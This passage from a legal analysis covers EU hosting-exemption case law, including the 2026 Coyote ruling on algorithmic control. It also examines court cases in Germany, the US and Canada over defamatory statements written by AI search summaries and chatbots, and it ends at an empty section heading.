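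The recital does not fit hosting very well. It refers to running a communication network and storing information temporarily to make transmission more efficient, which describes an access provider, whereas a web host may keep a file for years. Another Advocate General, Niilo Jääskinen, made this objection in the eBay case, but the Court had already begun applying the recital to hosts and continued to do so.

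### Google's ads, eBay's listings and YouTube's recommendations

In *Google France* (2010), the fashion house Louis Vuitton complained about the paid links that Google showed with its search results. Advertisers chose the search terms that triggered their links, and sellers of imitation goods had chosen Vuitton's trade marks. The Court held that Google could use the exemption if its role was neutral. Google did not lose its neutrality merely by charging for the service, setting the price, giving advertisers general information or matching their keywords to users' searches. Any help it gave in writing the ads or choosing the keywords would be relevant, but the Court left the French courts to decide what Google had done.

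The judges knew that Google's software controlled how the ads appeared and ranked them partly by how much advertisers paid. They did not suggest that Google would lose the exemption for this alone.

*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) concerned cosmetics sold on eBay, some counterfeit and some samples not meant for sale. The Court again accepted that an operator could store listings, set the terms of sale and take a fee without losing its neutrality. But if eBay had helped a seller by "optimising the presentation" of particular offers, or by promoting them, it had played an active role and could not use the exemption for those offers. Even a neutral operator would lose the exemption if it knew of facts from which a diligent business should have recognised the illegality. It might learn those facts from its own investigations or from a sufficiently precise complaint.

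The reference to investigations made it risky for operators to look for illegal listings. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* links uncertainty about such voluntary checks to the drafting of the DSA. Under Article 7 of the DSA, an operator that acts diligently and in good faith does not lose the exemption solely because it searches for and removes illegal content.

Ten years after *L'Oréal*, the Court decided *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). The music producer Frank Peterson had sued YouTube over Sarah Brightman recordings that users had uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-storage service Cyando over books. The Court held that an operator loses the exemption through knowledge only if it knows about specific illegal items. General awareness that people use the service illegally is not enough. YouTube did not gain specific knowledge merely because its software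 indexed videos, let users search them and recommended them according to users' profiles. A complaint had to contain enough information for the operator to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which is a more favourable standard for operators than the one English law applied to Demon.

Under *YouTube and Cyando*, the owner of the online ads office does not lose the exemption just because he knows that some of his ads must be unlawful. EU legislators later repeated the passage about indexing, searching and recommending in recital 22 of the DSA. But that passage concerns only what an operator knows, while recital 42 also mentions control. The Court had not yet decided whether an operator with control but no knowledge would lose the exemption.

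### Drivers' warnings about police checks

Coyote System, a French company, runs a driving assistance service. Drivers report what they see on the road, including police checks, and the service relays the reports to other drivers in real time. EFF points out that Coyote combined the reports into what the Advocate General called a new "information layer", rather than just forwarding each message. A driver presumably sees a warning at a point on the road and not the separate messages behind it.

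French law lets the authorities order such services to hide users' reports near certain roadside checks, such as drink-driving tests or searches for people wanted for serious crimes. As Szpunar explains, an order can last up to two hours for alcohol and drug tests and up to twelve for other checks. It can cover roads within ten kilometres of the checkpoint, or two kilometres in a built-up area. The authorities tell the operator which roads to cover and for how long, but not why. An operator that disobeys commits an offence punishable by two years in prison and a €30,000 fine.

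Coyote asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree implementing this law. It argued, among other things, that the orders would force it to monitor everything its users sent, contrary to Article 15. The French court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which joined it to a case in which two Czech operators of pornographic websites, WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, challenged a French requirement to verify users' ages.

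Much of the judgment of June 16, 2026 is about which country may regulate an online service. Normally only the member state where the operator is established may do so. France therefore could not impose a general age-verification rule on sites established elsewhere in the Union. It could send a proportionate order to an individual operator for reasons such as protecting minors. Except in urgent cases, it first had to ask the operator's home state to act and had to notify both that state and the European Commission.

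The judges then turned to the hosting exemption. The French court had not specifically asked about it, according to Church's *EU – The end of the hosting defence as we know it* (2026), but Coyote's argument about monitoring assumed that Coyote was a host. ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) sets out the judges' reasoning.

The Court started from the familiar rule that a host's conduct must be technical, automatic and passive. It then held that knowledge and control are "alternative and independent of each other". An operator that controls the information it stores cannot use the exemption, even if automation keeps it from ever becoming aware of that information.

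An operator can exercise this control through an algorithm that it sets up in advance, even if nobody at the company later intervenes to promote, change or delete a particular item. The algorithm must determine "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" information is shown or withheld, so "mere categorisation and indexation" is not enough. Dirkzwager's *New CJEU judgment* quotes a further requirement, that the operator does this "in its own interest or that of its service".

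An operator with such control is not providing a hosting service. According to Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026), it also loses the protection of the ban on general monitoring duties.

The Court thus changed the legal effect of automation. In *Designtechnica*, the absence of human input had helped Google. Under *Coyote*, the decision to build the algorithm in a certain way counts as human input, even when the algorithm runs unattended. The reasoning in *Duffy* is similar, but there Google had a defence until it received notice, whereas an operator with control under *Coyote* loses the hosting exemption even if nobody has complained.

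The Court left Coyote's status to the Conseil d'État without finding that Coyote had this control. The Conseil d'État must examine how the software handles drivers' reports and whether it does more than categorise and index them (García Vidal, 2026, *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*).

Coyote's argument about monitoring would fail in either case. The Court held that even a host may have to obey an order limited to particular roads and hours, because software can hide the relevant reports without anyone reading them. It relied on *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a 2019 decision that allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one a court had found illegal. The judges could therefore have answered the question about monitoring without deciding what counts as control. Courts throughout the Union will still have to take the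 passage on control seriously, because it is a considered interpretation by the Grand Chamber, the fifteen-judge panel that hears the Court's most important cases.

### Where categorising ends

Suppose the online ads office sorts its ads by trade and lists the newest first. The owner should be able to keep the exemption, because trade headings are plainly categories and the dates help customers find recent ads. Now suppose he puts the most-clicked ads at the top. The accusation against the plumber may rise quickly, and the office earns more when people click. He would probably lose the exemption, even though nobody has read the ad, because the algorithm sets the order of priority in his interest.

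Search engines are harder to classify. RPC's *The hosting defence* notes that the Court's exception covers categorising and indexing that make information more accessible, which fairly describes what a search engine does. Yet a search engine's usefulness depends on showing some pages before others. The requirement that the operator act in its own interest or that of its service does not help much to classify search engines, because a company that gives its users better results usually benefits too. Even a list with the newest ads first has an order of priority chosen by the owner.

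Moderation is also a difficulty, because a filter that blocks some posts determines whether information goes out. Church thinks the ruling may remove the exemption from any service that uses an automatic recommendation or moderation system. If so, it would recreate the problem in *Prodigy*.

The DSA may prevent part of this. The *Coyote* judges were interpreting the older directive, and the Irish Examiner's *EU Court of Justice ruling may have just radically changed social media* points out that they did not mention the DSA. Article 7 should protect an operator that diligently filters for illegal content, but it covers only measures against illegal content and measures that the law requires. Prodigy's program looked for offensive words, most of which are lawful. Article 7 has no equivalent of the words "otherwise objectionable" in Section 230. An operator that blocks insults to keep its site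 pleasant would have to argue that this is not the kind of control the Court meant.

The DSA gives operators less help on recommendations. Recital 22 states only that recommending items does not amount to specific knowledge of illegal ones, but after *Coyote* an operator can lose the exemption without knowledge. Recital 18, which Church quotes, withholds the exemption from an operator whose active role gives it "knowledge of, or control over, that information". The word "or" supports the Court's view that either knowledge or control is enough to lose the exemption. Recital 18 also excludes information that comes from the operator itself, and a Munich court has refused Google the exemption for its AI-written summaries.

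Church doubts that the DSA would change the outcome, though he thinks its many new duties for platforms might prompt the Court to reconsider. EFF also expects that the judges would have reached the same decision.

### What a claimant still has to prove

The exemption is a defence, and an operator without it is liable only if some other law makes it so. The subheading of *Information society services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment, is therefore too simple in describing service providers as "liable for the content and information they control".

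In Church's example of a defamatory post on a social network, the injured person would still have to show that the network was a publisher under the relevant country's law, which varies within the Union. National judges may now have to answer questions they could avoid while the exemption protected most platforms. An Irish court, for example, might have to choose between the approaches in *Designtechnica* and *Duffy*, and then consider Ireland's statutory defence of innocent publication.

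Trade mark owners face a similar problem, because they could defeat the exemption and still fail to show that the operator had infringed their mark. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) presents the ruling as strengthening their position, but in *Google France* the Court held that Google did not itself "use" Vuitton's trade marks when it let advertisers select them as keywords, and in *L'Oréal* it reached the same conclusion about eBay and the marks in its customers' listings. Copyright owners already have a separate regime under a 2019 directive, which makes large content-sharing services directly responsible for unlicensed uploads unless they take certain precautions. The hosting exemption does not apply in that situation.

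According to an article on State of Digital Publishing, someone who loses money through an ad that a platform has promoted would also have to show that the ad was unlawful and that its promotion caused the loss. If the victim had searched for the advertiser by name, the promotion might have made no difference.

Still, losing the exemption can be serious for an operator that responds quickly to complaints. A host that learns of an illegal item can keep its protection by promptly removing it. An operator with control is not a host, so the exemption does not protect it from liability for what happened before the removal. Prompt action helps only if national law gives it some effect, as the defence of innocent dissemination often does.

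FSP's *ECJ clarification when smaller platforms risk losing the hosting exemption* notes that Britain kept its version of the hosting exemption in regulations from 2002. British courts may consider *Coyote* but do not have to follow it, because the Court decided it after Britain left the Union.

### The dispute over the ruling

EFF argues that the Court has confused control over content with control over how it appears. Every host has some power over what its users post, and if that were enough, the exemption would protect almost nobody. EFF prefers the phrase "intellectual control of that content", from the Advocate General's opinion in *YouTube and Cyando*. On this view, an operator should lose protection for making the information its own, but not for choosing the order in which it appears.

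This criticism slightly overstates the ruling. The Court required the operator to have used an algorithm to determine how posts spread, and did not treat the power to delete or rearrange them as enough for control. But EFF is right that an operator doesn't learn what an item contains by choosing the order in which items appear. The algorithm that moves the plumber ad up may respond only to clicks, in which case the owner has decided to favour popular ads without having had a chance to judge this one.

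EFF also relies on *YouTube and Cyando*, in which the Court assumed that a service with automated recommendations could generally qualify for the exemption, though EFF admits that the Court was mainly discussing knowledge. *Google France* is harder to reconcile with the new test. In that 2010 case, the Court noted that Google ranked paid links partly by price, which is a clear case of setting an order of priority in the operator's own interest, but it still left the exemption open to Google. *L'Oréal* supports the new ruling better, since it already treated promoting particular offers as an active role.

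EFF's argument from the DSA is fairly strong. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and requires the largest ones to assess the risks their systems create. EFF says that during the negotiations, legislators rejected proposals to withdraw the exemption from platforms that organise or promote content. It would be odd to regulate recommendation systems in such detail if platforms using them normally lost the exemption in the same law. The argument isn't conclusive, because a platform can owe those duties whether or not it has the exemption.

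Supporters of the ruling make two different arguments. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* plays down the change. It notes that the Court cited *YouTube and Cyando* with no sign of overruling it, and concludes that basic recommendations remain compatible with a neutral role. The law firm De Bandt also resists the idea that every algorithm will make an operator lose the exemption. This reading would limit the disruption, but it is hard to reconcile with the Court's words. A system that recommends videos according to users' profiles determines which videos each person sees first. Wesley Horion of Pinsent Masons thinks the judgment significantly narrows the traditional idea of passive hosting, a reading that seems closer to the text.

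An article from Edge Hill University defends the ruling on principle. It argues that protection should depend on what a company does with information as well as where it came from, though it accepts that hosting immunity survives the judgment. The writer of an accusation may expect a few dozen readers, but a platform that pushes it into people's feeds may decide to show it to a million strangers. That is a good reason to treat the platform differently from a company that only stores the post. American judges accepted that Facebook was doing an editor's work through its feed, but Section 230 required them to protect that work.

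The ruling would be easier to defend if the Court had relied on what was unusual about Coyote. EFF suggests that the nature of the service may have influenced the judges, and regrets that they did not mention the "information layer". A company that combines many reports into one warning creates something that no user wrote, much as Google's software did with the photographs in *Trkulja*. A test based on that contribution could have denied Coyote the exemption without putting it in doubt for every service that ranks posts.

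Hong Kong's highest court was also more cautious in *Fevaworks*, where an operator was strictly liable only if it met conditions about both knowledge and control. Under *Coyote*, either one can remove the exemption. The consequences differ, since losing the exemption does not make anyone strictly liable. But a national court that wanted to limit the effect of *Coyote* could require both before treating a platform as a publisher under its own libel law.

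### Checking ads before they appear

The Court had limited the exemption in a different way in December 2025. Russmedia owned the Romanian classifieds site that published the false ad for sexual services. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that the woman won at first instance, but that a court cleared Russmedia on appeal because it was merely a host. The Romanian Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice whether the exemption applied to a complaint about personal data.

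The Court held that Russmedia could not use the e-Commerce Directive's exemption against a claim that it had breached its duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because the Directive leaves data protection to separate legislation. Under the GDPR, a company that helps decide why and how to process personal data is a "controller" and has duties of its own. Russmedia and the person who posted the ad were joint controllers of the data in it.

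Before publication, the site must identify ads that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. Mondaq's *CJEU Russmedia platforms responsible for personal data in advertisements* adds that the site must refuse the ad if it cannot establish that consent, and must take technical measures to limit further copying.

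In practice the site has to examine every ad to find the sensitive ones. Article 15 forbids a general duty to monitor, but the Court did not let Russmedia rely on it either. Software could probably do most of the searching, but it cannot tell from the words of an ad who is posting it. The site would need some proof of identity, which makes anonymous advertising difficult and means collecting more personal data. EFF complains that the Court paid little attention to this loss of privacy or to ways of reconciling the two sets of rules.

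Church notes that the Court in *Russmedia* did not make clear whether the same checks apply to user-generated content in general. Even if they do, the plumber might not benefit, because an accusation of theft is personal data but is not in the same category as data about health, religion or sex life. The GDPR has a separate provision for data about criminal offences.

*AGCOM v Google Ireland*, a case involving the Italian communications regulator, concerned how Google's knowledge affected its liability for videos by members of YouTube's Partner Programme, which shares advertising revenue with creators. Google reviews creators' eligibility for the programme, and EFF objects that the Court seems to have inferred specific knowledge of illegal content from those reviews. The inference is reasonable if a reviewer watched the illegal video and could see what was wrong with it. It is much weaker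 if the creator uploaded the video after joining, because Google could not have learned what a later video would contain from an earlier review of the channel.

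## When the machine writes the statement itself

Section 230 and the hosting exemption protect an operator only for information that somebody else provided, not for statements the law attributes to the operator itself. When software only stored, sorted and displayed what people had typed, it was usually clear whose statement an item was. Generative AI makes this harder to tell because it turns other people's material into new sentences.

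Suppose the owner of the online ads office adds a program that reads the ads and writes a short profile of each tradesman. One customer's ad complains about the plumber's prices, and another mentions a thief with the same surname. The program combines the two and writes that the plumber was convicted of theft. No customer made that accusation, so the plumber has no customer to sue, and supporters of the knowledge argument can no longer say the customer is the real wrongdoer. But the owner didn't write the sentence either, and he hasn't read it.

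### Suggestions in a search box

Courts first faced a small version of this problem with autocomplete, which suggests search terms as someone types. In May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case brought by a businessman and his company, who objected that Google suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after his name. A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), summarised that judgment in its own decision on AI-written text. The federal court had held that Google was in principle responsible for the suggestions as its own. It reasoned that Google's role was not purely technical, automatic and passive, because its program processed users' past searches and combined words from them.

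However, they treated Google's wrong as a failure to prevent harm, and limited its liability to what it could reasonably have prevented. Normally that meant suggestions it already knew might be unlawful. So although the suggestions were Google's own content, Google had roughly a distributor's liability for them rather than a newspaper's, as it later did for the extracts in *Duffy*.

Five weeks later, France's Court of Cassation decided for Google in a case about an insurance company, Lyonnaise de Garantie, whose name Google completed with the French word for "crook". The court reasoned that the process was purely automatic and its results random, so Google could not have intended to make the remark or to give the words any meaning beyond their appearing side by side. Mr Justice Eady had reasoned similarly about search extracts in *Designtechnica*. "Random" is a poor description, because the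 suggestions depended on what people had searched for, and Google had chosen to display them.

In *Yeung v Google* (2014), Albert Yeung, a Hong Kong entertainment businessman, complained that Google's search suggestions linked his name to triads, the local criminal gangs. Google asked the court to reject the case at the outset, but the judge refused. She held that Yeung had a good arguable case that Google was a publisher of the suggestions, and did not have to decide whether it was liable.

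A suggestion is ambiguous. Someone who sees "theft" after the plumber's name may conclude that he steals, or only that other people have wondered whether he does. Those people also supplied the words, even if the software selected which ones to repeat. When an AI system answers in full sentences, its operator has much less room to argue that the meaning is ambiguous or that other people supplied the words.

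### The false summary in Munich

On January 20, 2026, somebody searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete had suggested that word after the shop's name. The results included an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes in response to a search. It began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions, demanding money they had already paid and often changing names and web addresses. It ended with advice for the reader. A search six days later produced a similar text.

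The overviews connected the publishing house and a related company with other businesses of poor reputation. The first source Google cited, a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, did not mention the publishers. An officer of the publishers swore that they had no connection with the other businesses, and Google produced no evidence of one.

The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced much the same text. Google asked for more information on February 24. A later version of the overview warned readers not to confuse the shop with one of the dubious businesses, but by then the publishers had applied for an injunction.

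German law lets people demand that someone stop unlawfully interfering with their rights, without having to prove fault. It distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm, from an indirect one, who contributes to harm that somebody else causes. Courts had treated a search engine as an indirect interferer unless a reasonable user would think it had made the content its own, and they had told judges to be cautious about finding this. On May 28, 2026, LG München I held that Google was a direct interferer.

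The court relied partly on the form of the text. Google's AI had answered the question, summarised the results in its own words and arranged them under headings that none of the linked pages used, rather than just listing links or displaying short extracts. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

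The judges gave most weight to the fact that Google's system had written claims in the overview that none of the sources made. No linked page connected the publishers with the other businesses or accused them of often changing their names.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes this as a distinction between authorship and retrieval. In *Trkulja*, Google's software had also created a new accusation, but only by rearranging existing material, whereas in the Munich case it wrote the sentences too.

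### Why the older protection did not apply

Google relied on a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act on ordinary search results only after a specific complaint reveals an obvious violation of somebody's rights. The court's main reasons were that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages could put search engines out of business. A search engine also usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it cannot easily investigate an accusation.

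According to LG München I, neither reason fitted AI Overviews. Users can find their way around the internet with links alone, so the summaries are convenient but not essential. Google can also check a summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with its source pages. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence.

Being able to compare a text with its sources reduces the burden on the operator. The owner of the ads office still cannot tell whether the plumber steals, but a second program could check whether any of the ads contains that accusation, and could withhold a profile that goes further than the ads do. The check would be imperfect, and it would miss an accusation copied correctly from a lying customer, but it would have caught the claims that mattered most in Munich.

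The autocomplete decision did not help Google either. There the program had suggested something to search for, while here it had supplied an answer.

Google also argued that readers could check the summary against the linked sources, and that everybody knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that people are normally liable for a false statement even if the reader could disprove it by further research. German courts already hold publications liable for a false front-page headline when it makes complete sense on its own. The overview also made complete sense on its own, and its text gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if readers had to check every link anyway, the summary would be much less useful than Google claimed.

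Finally, the court considered what would happen to the publishers if Google had only a search engine's duties. They could not have sued the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the accusations. They could have made Google act only if the falsehood was obvious, and otherwise they would have had no effective remedy against anyone.

This is the best argument in the judgment, because it applies even if one accepts everything Google said about how search engines work. Much of the case for protecting intermediaries assumes that someone else is the author. But the argument doesn't justify the whole result. Customers on review sites had complained of missing digital content, payment demands and poor service, and the overview repeated complaints of that kind. The publishers could in principle have pursued those reviewers or the sites. The court still held Google responsible,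 because Google had put the complaints into its own words, and it required Google to prove them true with more than anonymous reviews.

A newspaper would face the same difficulty if it reported such reviews as fact. The rule is demanding for a summary program because an accurate paraphrase of somebody else's accusation can be the operator's own content, at least when the program drops the words that mark it as an opinion or a complaint.

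The court also treated some of the sentences as opinions, which normally have strong constitutional protection in Germany. It gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing them because an algorithm had produced them and they reflected no one's convictions. Google was thus responsible for the opinions as its own statements but had less freedom to express them than a human critic would have had. This is consistent, since a company can be responsible for its product's output without believing it. American courts might be less willing to give such opinions reduced protection after *Moody*, which gave some algorithmic feeds First Amendment protection.

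LG München I said that one might consider requiring Google to check a summary only after a complaint. It left the question open because the publishers had complained twice and Google had not compared the text with its sources. The order was an injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Damages would ordinarily have required proof of fault. The decision therefore does not establish that Google must pay for every false summary from the moment it appears.

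Google won on two minor points, and the court ordered it to pay 80% of the court costs. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in June that Google would appeal. The injunction was therefore not final, and a higher court could still narrow or reverse the reasoning.

### Berlin: the same feature in a trade mark case

Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), decided a case about AI Overviews and AI Mode, a version of Google's search that lets users ask follow-up questions. The claimant belonged to a perfume group. When users asked for "scent twins" of its perfumes, cheaper products that imitate the smell, Google's AI named some and linked to their sellers. Advertisements for the originals and the imitations sometimes appeared above the summary.

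The perfume company sued Google for trade mark infringement and unfair competition, arguing that Google had created new content and controlled how it appeared. It said expressly that it was not accusing Google of ignoring a complaint.

The judges rejected the trade mark claim because Google had not itself "used" the marks. Under EU law, a user of a mark must have some control over the use and make it part of its own commercial communication. The judges held that Google did not steer the content of the summaries or give the impression that they were its own advertising. It only created the technical conditions for presenting what other websites said. The Court of Justice had reasoned similarly about keyword advertising in *Google France*. The unfair competition claim also failed.

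Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two rulings as markedly different views of the operator's role. The law firm prefers the Berlin view because AI summaries depend on users' questions and outside sources, and attributing all of them to the operator could lead the operator to suppress too much.

The outcomes conflict less than they appear to. A magazine that prints a list of perfumes resembling a famous one has made its own statement and would be liable if the list libelled somebody, but it has not necessarily used the trade mark to sell anything. In the Berlin case, the comparisons also came from the websites that Google summarised, so the court did not have to deal with an invented accusation.

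The courts disagree mainly about whether Google controls the text. LG München I attributed the text to Google because only Google could influence the algorithms, while LG Berlin II found that Google did not steer it. Both are right in a sense, because Google decides how the system selects and summarises pages, but nobody there decides what it will write about a particular perfume or publisher. The search engine cases had the same ambiguity, with Eady considering the particular extract and the Australian judges considering the program. For a false statement of fact, the Munich approach is more persuasive, since no one else could have prevented the error.

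Grünecker also finds support for Berlin in an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat every output as authored by the AI provider. But the code is not binding law, and because it concerns transparency, its drafters had little reason to settle who is liable for a libel.

Vetrugno sees the German courts as converging on liability and lists earlier decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, under competition law. The Hamburg case involved a chatbot's false statement. The Hamm court relied on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore be the first national court to consider the issue. Vetrugno's conclusion that any company offering a generative system to the public "now owns what that system says" is premature.

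### Walters: a reader who did not believe it

In the United States, OpenAI won the first major libel judgment over AI-written text. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

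The Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. According to a post on the media law blog Inforrm, the court had three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the text as stating facts, Walters had not proved fault, and he had no recoverable damages.

Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) explains how much the first reason depended on the circumstances. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could not open the document Riehl linked to, and OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate answers. Riehl had seen invented answers before. He also had the real complaint, and within about ninety minutes he established that the summary was false.

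The result is sensible on those facts, because a warning that the program cannot open a document should make anybody doubt its summary of that document. The decision would be much less convincing as a general rule that disclaimers prevent liability, since a newspaper cannot protect itself by printing "may contain errors" at the foot of each page. The Munich judges rejected a similar argument about readers' caution, but their case concerned a summary shown to the public at the top of a search page. Readers are also unlikely to become more cautious as the systems become more accurate, because a person who gets ninety-nine good answers has less reason to check the next one.

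Inforrm doubts that Walters would have won in England either. A claimant there must show that a statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to his reputation, and an accusation seen by one reader who soon disbelieved it could hardly have done so. An English court would also have to decide who had published an AI-written statement, a question that remains open.

### Proving fault when no person chose the words

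The court's second reason in *Walters* raises a more general problem. Under *Sullivan*, a public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Lawyers usually prove this from what a reporter or editor knew. But a language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, and the company's employees do not see an answer before the user does.

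Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it released a program it knew sometimes invented facts. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court rejected this argument as proof of either negligence or actual malice. It accepted expert evidence about OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew this answer was false.

If knowing the general risk of error were enough to show actual malice, almost every false answer about a public figure would satisfy *Sullivan*, and the rule would become close to strict liability. But if the company must know about the particular answer, no public figure could win a suit over the first false answer, however badly the company had designed the system. The same choice between general and specific knowledge arose for websites that carry users' posts. Requiring specific knowledge is harder to justify here, because the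 company's own system created the falsehood.

Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, courts would ask whether the company took reasonable care instead of looking for a mental state. A lawyers' commentary, Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), predicts that courts will consider whether a company was reckless in designing, training or deploying a model, or in failing to correct it after a complaint. A newspaper usually hears that an article is false after printing it, whereas an AI system may write the same falsehood again for the next user. A complaint about one answer can therefore be evidence of what the company knew when the system produced a later one.

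Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has based much of his case on that point. In December 2023 he publicly told Google that Bard, its chatbot at the time, was falsely connecting him with a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him about it but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent Google's legal department further complaints on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs that he says appeared between August 14 and October 17, including false accusations of rape, having a criminal record and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol.

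On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, holding that Starbuck's claims about publication, actual malice and harm were sufficient for the case to continue (Adams, 2026). She distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had decided it after both sides had gathered evidence, while she could not yet tell which warnings Google had shown to which users. Delaware law did not require Starbuck to prove that readers had believed the accusations.

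Precedent requires a claimant to show that the people in a company who were responsible for a publication had the necessary state of mind. It isn't clear who those people are when software writes the text. Google argued that complaints to its lawyers did not prove what its engineers knew. Adams noted that few decisions apply this rule to AI and would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for policing the outputs. She thought it possible that the complaints had identified the same falsehoods and reached the right people, and that those people had done nothing.

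Some of the other allegations are much weaker. Starbuck relies on text generated by Google's AI, according to which it had spread falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and Google had deliberately built in a bias against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that, by his own account, constantly invented things. This is a good objection, because a chatbot normally has no record of what it wrote to other people, and its output about its own design may be as unreliable as its output about Starbuck. Adams accepted the allegations only because Delaware law requires at this stage that success be possible, not probable. Starbuck will need better evidence later, such as Google's internal records and testimony from people who saw the accusations.

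He will also have to deal with the difference between a repeated falsehood and a new one. If his letters complained about an invented rape accusation and the system produced it again, Google's inaction looks reckless. But one later output said he had shot a man in the leg. A complaint about other inventions would have warned Google that its system was unreliable about him, but not that it would make this particular claim. Google could perhaps have stopped the system from answering questions about him until it had fixed the problem. It is an open question whether *Sullivan* allows a court to infer recklessness from Google's failure to do that.

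Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar claims by its chatbot. Quinn Emanuel reports that the case settled in August 2025 and that Meta reportedly agreed to hire Starbuck as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the effect of his complaints.

### Companies, private people and mistaken identity

In the United States, a private claimant usually has to prove only negligence. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the strongest case of this kind. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* recounts the company's allegation that Google had led former customers to believe Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company.

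Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to readers who apparently believed the statement and acted on it. Quinn Emanuel puts the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars, although Wolf River claims between $110 million and $210 million. As in the Munich case, the overview also cited sources that, according to the complaint, did not support the accusation. If so, comparing the overview with the cited pages would have revealed the error.

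So far the dispute has largely been about which court should hear it. Wolf River sued in Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court. In January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had moved it too late, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports. The case went back to state court without a decision on whether Google was negligent or had published the statement.

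*MacIsaac v. Google* could test a stricter rule. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender, apparently by confusing him with another man. Canada's Supreme Court declined to adopt the actual malice rule in 1995, and Canadian libel law still does not generally require a claimant to prove fault. If the case reaches trial and the court treats Google as the primary publisher of the summary, MacIsaac would not have to show what any employee knew or that Google was careless. Google would presumably plead innocent dissemination, as it did in *Duffy*, but that defence fits less well here because a distributor normally passes on somebody else's statement.

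### Does Section 230 cover AI-written text?

None of these American rulings decided whether Section 230 protects an AI company. The Georgia court did not rely on it in *Walters*. In *Starbuck*, Adams considered three arguments for dismissal, and Section 230 was not one of them. Quinn Emanuel describes the question as unsettled.

The statute's wording favours claimants. An operator loses protection for information it is responsible for creating even "in part", which seems to describe a company whose system composes a false accusation. At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that generating text with AI could go beyond choosing and digesting content, in which case it would not be protected.

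An AI company has two reasonable replies. One is that the user's prompt supplies some of the content. If someone tells a chatbot to write that the plumber is a thief, the accusation comes from the user, and the program resembles a word processor. This reply is weak when the user asks a neutral question, as Riehl did. It isn't much stronger when the user asks whether a business is a scam, because a question is not an assertion. In the Munich case, the word "scam" also came from Google's own suggestions.

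The other reply is that the statute expressly includes services whose software can "digest" content. A short summary that faithfully reproduces a source is arguably a digest of information that the source provided. That would be a sensible place to draw the line, because the injured person can still sue the original author. The Munich court took a different approach and treated the accusations in customer reviews as Google's own simply because Google had reworded them.

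A case about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, illustrates how little a program needs to add to create a false accusation. Jeffery Battle taught about aerospace, and Jeffrey Battle was a convicted terrorist. Quinn Emanuel quotes a Bing summary that described the first man's career and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each half was true of one of the men, but Bing joined them into an accusation that no source had made. On the better reading of Section 230, Microsoft would be at least partly responsible for creating that accusation, even though others had provided nearly all of the information. The court did not decide the question, because it sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024.

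A stricter reading of "in part" could affect more ordinary search features. If adding a single linking word can create new information, adding a headline or translating the text might too. Courts have usually asked whether the operator contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Applied to AI, that test would still protect a correct spelling change or a neutral heading, but it would expose the company to liability for the word "however" in Battle's case.

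### When the program speaks for its owner

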